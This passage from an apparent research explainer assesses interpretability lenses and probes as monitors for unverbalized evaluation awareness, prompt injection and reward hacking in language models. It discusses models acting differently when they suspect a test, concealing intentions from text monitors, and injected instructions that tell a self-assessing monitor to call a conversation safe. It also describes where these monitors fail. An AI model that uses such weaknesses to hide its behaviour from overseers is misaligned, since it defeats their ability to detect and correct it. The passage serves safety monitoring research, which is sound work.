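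Gurnee and colleagues also ran three checks that don't need these labels. In the first, they steered the model towards "test" or "ordinary conversation" during six sets of evaluations, and the score moved in the expected direction on all six. This is reassuring but not surprising, since the steering direction and the score both come from words about testing.

They also rewrote prompts from eleven sets of evaluations to look like real use while keeping the underlying task. The average score fell on all eleven, and statistically significantly on eight. But the rewriting removed signs of a test from the text, so the score may have depended on those signs even where the model hadn't concluded that it was being tested.

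The last check compared sixteen sets of evaluations with real use of Claude inside Anthropic. Scores in real use centered near 1.0, while the highest-scoring evaluations, including blackmail and sycophancy, scored two to three units higher. Twelve of the sixteen scored above coding sessions, and ten scored above ordinary chats. The others may be realistic enough to resemble real use, or the model may recognize them as evaluations in a way that "fictional" and "simulation" don't capture.

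These checks compare averages, which can be informative even when single scores are unreliable. Averaging over 100 transcripts makes random noise ten times smaller. A developer could therefore use the score to learn which evaluations look artificial to the model, or whether rewriting an evaluation made it more convincing. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the transcripts share. For example, an evaluation about short stories might score high because of its topic.

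### Why most alarms would be false

An alarm about a single conversation can't benefit from averaging. Estimating how often such an alarm would be correct requires a false positive rate, which an AUC doesn't determine by itself. One way to get an illustrative figure is to assume that scores follow a normal distribution in both groups, with the same spread. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.853 gives a d of about 1.48. To catch 80 percent of true cases, the threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations below their average. That is only 0.64 above the average for harmless cases, and about 26 percent of them exceed it.

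Applied to all 94,000 positions, this and two stricter thresholds would give:

| Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 158 | about 24,400 | 1 in 155 |
| 50% | 6.9% | 99 | about 6,500 | 1 in 66 |
| 20% | 1.0% | 40 | about 940 | 1 in 25 |

The real scores may not be normally distributed, and "correct" here means only that the lens agrees with the NLA pipeline. Still, the result is far worse than the one in thirty that came from assuming a 5 percent false positive rate.

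For half the alarms to be correct at 80 percent recall, the AUC would have to be about 0.996 under the same assumptions, and the false positive rate about 0.17 percent. The sample is too small to show whether a better lens reaches that level, because 0.17 percent of the 594 unflagged positions is only about one false alarm.

A judge could remove many false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of correct alarms and rejects 99 percent of false ones. At the first threshold, about 143 correct alarms and 244 false ones would remain, so 37 percent would be correct. But the judge would have to examine about a quarter of all positions, and a 99 percent rejection rate is optimistic when the transcript contains so little evidence.

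The same score is more useful where test awareness is common. At the first threshold, an alarm multiplies the odds of awareness by 0.80/0.26, or about three. If awareness occurs at 0.2 percent of positions, an alarm raises the probability to only about 0.6 percent. If an auditor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model has recognized a particular test, an alarm raises it to 57 percent. This fits Nanda's view that a J-lens signal during an evaluation would increase his estimate by "a moderate amount" even if the model's output didn't mention being tested.

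### A model that marks suspected tests

A better test of these methods needs labels that don't come from another interpretability tool. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides such labels by training a model to mark its answers when it believes it is being evaluated. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about fictional "X100" models that mark such answers with the symbol §. They then trained it on reasoning from which another model had removed any discussion of tests or the symbol.

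When the system prompt identified the model as an X100, the model added the symbol to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and to 14.8 percent of its answers to real users' prompts from WildChat. Adding a statement that this wasn't an evaluation lowered the rate below 1 percent on every dataset. The symbol therefore seems to depend on how the model represents its situation, as well as on the format of the question.

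However, the symbol captures only one kind of awareness. The original Qwen model sometimes remarks that a question looks like an exam item and sometimes that the user is trying to test it. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that drew the exam remark (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those that drew the remark about the user (−0.09). In workplace scenarios like the blackmail one, the original model suspected the user's intentions in 13.5 percent of cases, but the trained model added the symbol in only 0.2 percent. Telling the trained model that the scenario was an evaluation raised this to 0.4 percent. The results below are therefore more about recognizing test questions than recognizing staged temptations.

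The researchers tried ten probes, 22 J-lens scores and several setups of an activation oracle, a trained reader that answers questions about hidden states. They built all of these from the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. Each method read a hidden state before the symbol appeared and had to predict whether it would appear. The best position for all three types was the last token before the model began to reason. The AUCs there were:

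| Prompts | Best probe | J-lens, two words | J-lens, longer lists | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real users' prompts | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH: reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench: harmful requests with hints of a test | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers: harmful tasks with placeholder text | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
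| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The two-word score, which had reached 0.853 on Claude, was close to chance. One likely reason is that "fictional" and "simulation" fit an invented blackmail plot better than an exam question. The longer lists worked better. Their score was the log-probability of a list with words like "exam", "benchmark" and "placeholder", minus that of a list with words like "customer", "production" and "real". An overseer may therefore need different word lists for different kinds of test.

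The J-lens's higher median doesn't show that it is the best method, because the researchers picked the longer-list score from 22 candidates after seeing how each did on these same prompts. They chose the best probe and oracle setup the same way. With the oracle's special training turned off, the best setup still reached a median of 0.580, so that training contributed little to its performance.

The BBH results are also hard to interpret because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A rule based on that word would therefore beat every method in the table. On the Triggers prompts, no method did clearly better than chance.

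Changing the position could even reverse the meaning of a score. On WildChat, the longer-list score had an AUC of 0.821 just before the reasoning, 0.477 halfway through it, and 0.242 at the first token of the user's message, where higher scores meant the symbol was less likely. An overseer who moved a monitor to a new position without retesting it could flag mostly the wrong cases.

The model may sometimes recognize a test only after it has started reasoning, in which case an early hidden state couldn't show that recognition. But the methods generally did no better at later positions. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states so much that the original model's lens decoded them incorrectly, as happened with the carried digits in Olmo. Fitting a new J-lens to the fine-tuned model would test this without labels, as long as the symbol was left out of the word lists.

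Even a moderate AUC can be useful when the target is common. On WildChat, the symbol appears in 14.8 percent of answers. With an AUC of 0.821 and 80 percent recall, about three alarms in ten would be correct, again assuming normal scores, compared with one in 155 at the higher AUC.

### Detecting attacks

A monitor can also look for attacks on the model, such as prompt injections. The J-lens showed "injection" and "fraud" while Claude read invented search results. Nanda was impressed because he wouldn't have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript. He suggests giving another language model the top ten words from every layer and position and asking it what stands out, so that the overseer doesn't have to choose words in advance. But with 25 layers, a text of 1,000 tokens would produce 250,000 words to read, and nobody knows how often the second model would report an attack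 where there was none.

In their 2023 work on the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues detected attacks without interpreting the predicted words. They trained an anomaly detector on how the lens's predictions changed from layer to layer on normal prompts, and the detector flagged prompts containing an injected instruction as unusual.

A detector like this finds unusual prompts, which aren't always malicious. A harmless request in a rare format could trigger it, and an attack that the model processes like an ordinary request could go undetected. The path also ends with the model's output probabilities, which anyone running the model can record without a lens. To show that reading hidden states helps, researchers would have to compare the full path with a detector that uses only those final probabilities.

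Text-based monitors are a strong baseline. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, prompting it to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. In the illustrative calculation above, the two-word J-lens score has a recall of only 20 percent at that rate. The tasks and labels differ, so these figures don't show which method is better, but to be useful against misuse by users, a lens would have to catch something that self-assessment misses.

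Self-assessment relies on the model to report honestly, which is reasonable when a user is trying to misuse the model but less so when the model itself has a reason to conceal something. An attacker might also inject an instruction to call the conversation safe.

Trained probes read hidden states directly, so they don't depend on the model reporting honestly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (gaining reward by cheating on a task) and probes that detect it in real time. For a known problem with plenty of examples, such a probe is the baseline for judging a lens. A lens has a clearer advantage when an overseer doesn't yet have examples to train a probe on.

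### Words, features or descriptions for an auditor

An automated auditor can combine clues from several positions, so it may get more from a readout than a fixed score does. Gurnee and colleagues had an AI agent assess 18 claims about Claude Opus 4.6, and tested it with the J-lens, an NLA and an SAE. Another model scored each assessment out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

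The agent did modestly better with the J-lens than with the SAE on four claims and worse on one. The J-lens matched or slightly beat the NLA on four of the six transcripts, including one of the blackmail scenario and one in which a rigged calculator returned a wrong result, but scored well below it on the other two.

One of these was the transcript in which the model answered 42 to a request for an odd number. One claim about it concerned whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The words "reward" and "contestant" hint that it did, but outside a sentence they don't show who achieved what, which may be why the agent found them inconclusive.

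The other was the transcript with the unrequested reply in Russian, where the J-lens agent scored 6.0 and the NLA agent 9.9. The readout showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka", so the J-lens agent concluded that the model had no specifically Russian representations before that point, which the NLA contradicted. This error is more worrying for an overseer than the cautious answer in the reward case, because the agent treated a missing word as evidence that the concept was absent.

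The J-lens agent was handicapped by being graded against NLA findings and by having a tool that showed only one layer, to match the earlier NLA tests. Its instructions, however, said that an idea is more credible when it appears at several layers or nearby positions. Nanda isn't sure whether the two poor results come from the lens, the setup or the labels. He finds the overall result exciting mainly because a J-lens is much easier to make than an NLA and takes less compute to run.

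### Current use in monitoring

Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses early in an investigation, for example after another monitor has caught a strange action. He considers it less useful for confirming them and suspects that a monitor for hidden deception would raise many false alarms. False leads are less of a problem in an investigation than in automatic monitoring, because each one takes a few minutes to check and there is already reason to think something went wrong.

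The J++ lens, a newer version described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, may reduce the noise. It groups the hidden states at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also includes the R-lens's changes to the backward pass and filters out words that appear without good reason. In their tests, it showed intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so an overseer can easily swap it into an existing monitor. The overseer would need to reset the threshold and would still have to measure false alarms, since a lens that finds more real concepts doesn't necessarily show fewer irrelevant ones.

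Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is that monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

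Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activations. Such monitors include probes and NLAs as well as vocabulary projections, so the argument isn't evidence that the J-lens is reliable enough for monitoring.

The cases a lens misses matter less if other monitors catch them, but thousands of false alarms would still overwhelm reviewers. An overseer could run the lens only on conversations that a text monitor has already flagged, where real cases are more common. But the lens would then miss any model that hides its intentions well enough to pass the text monitor.
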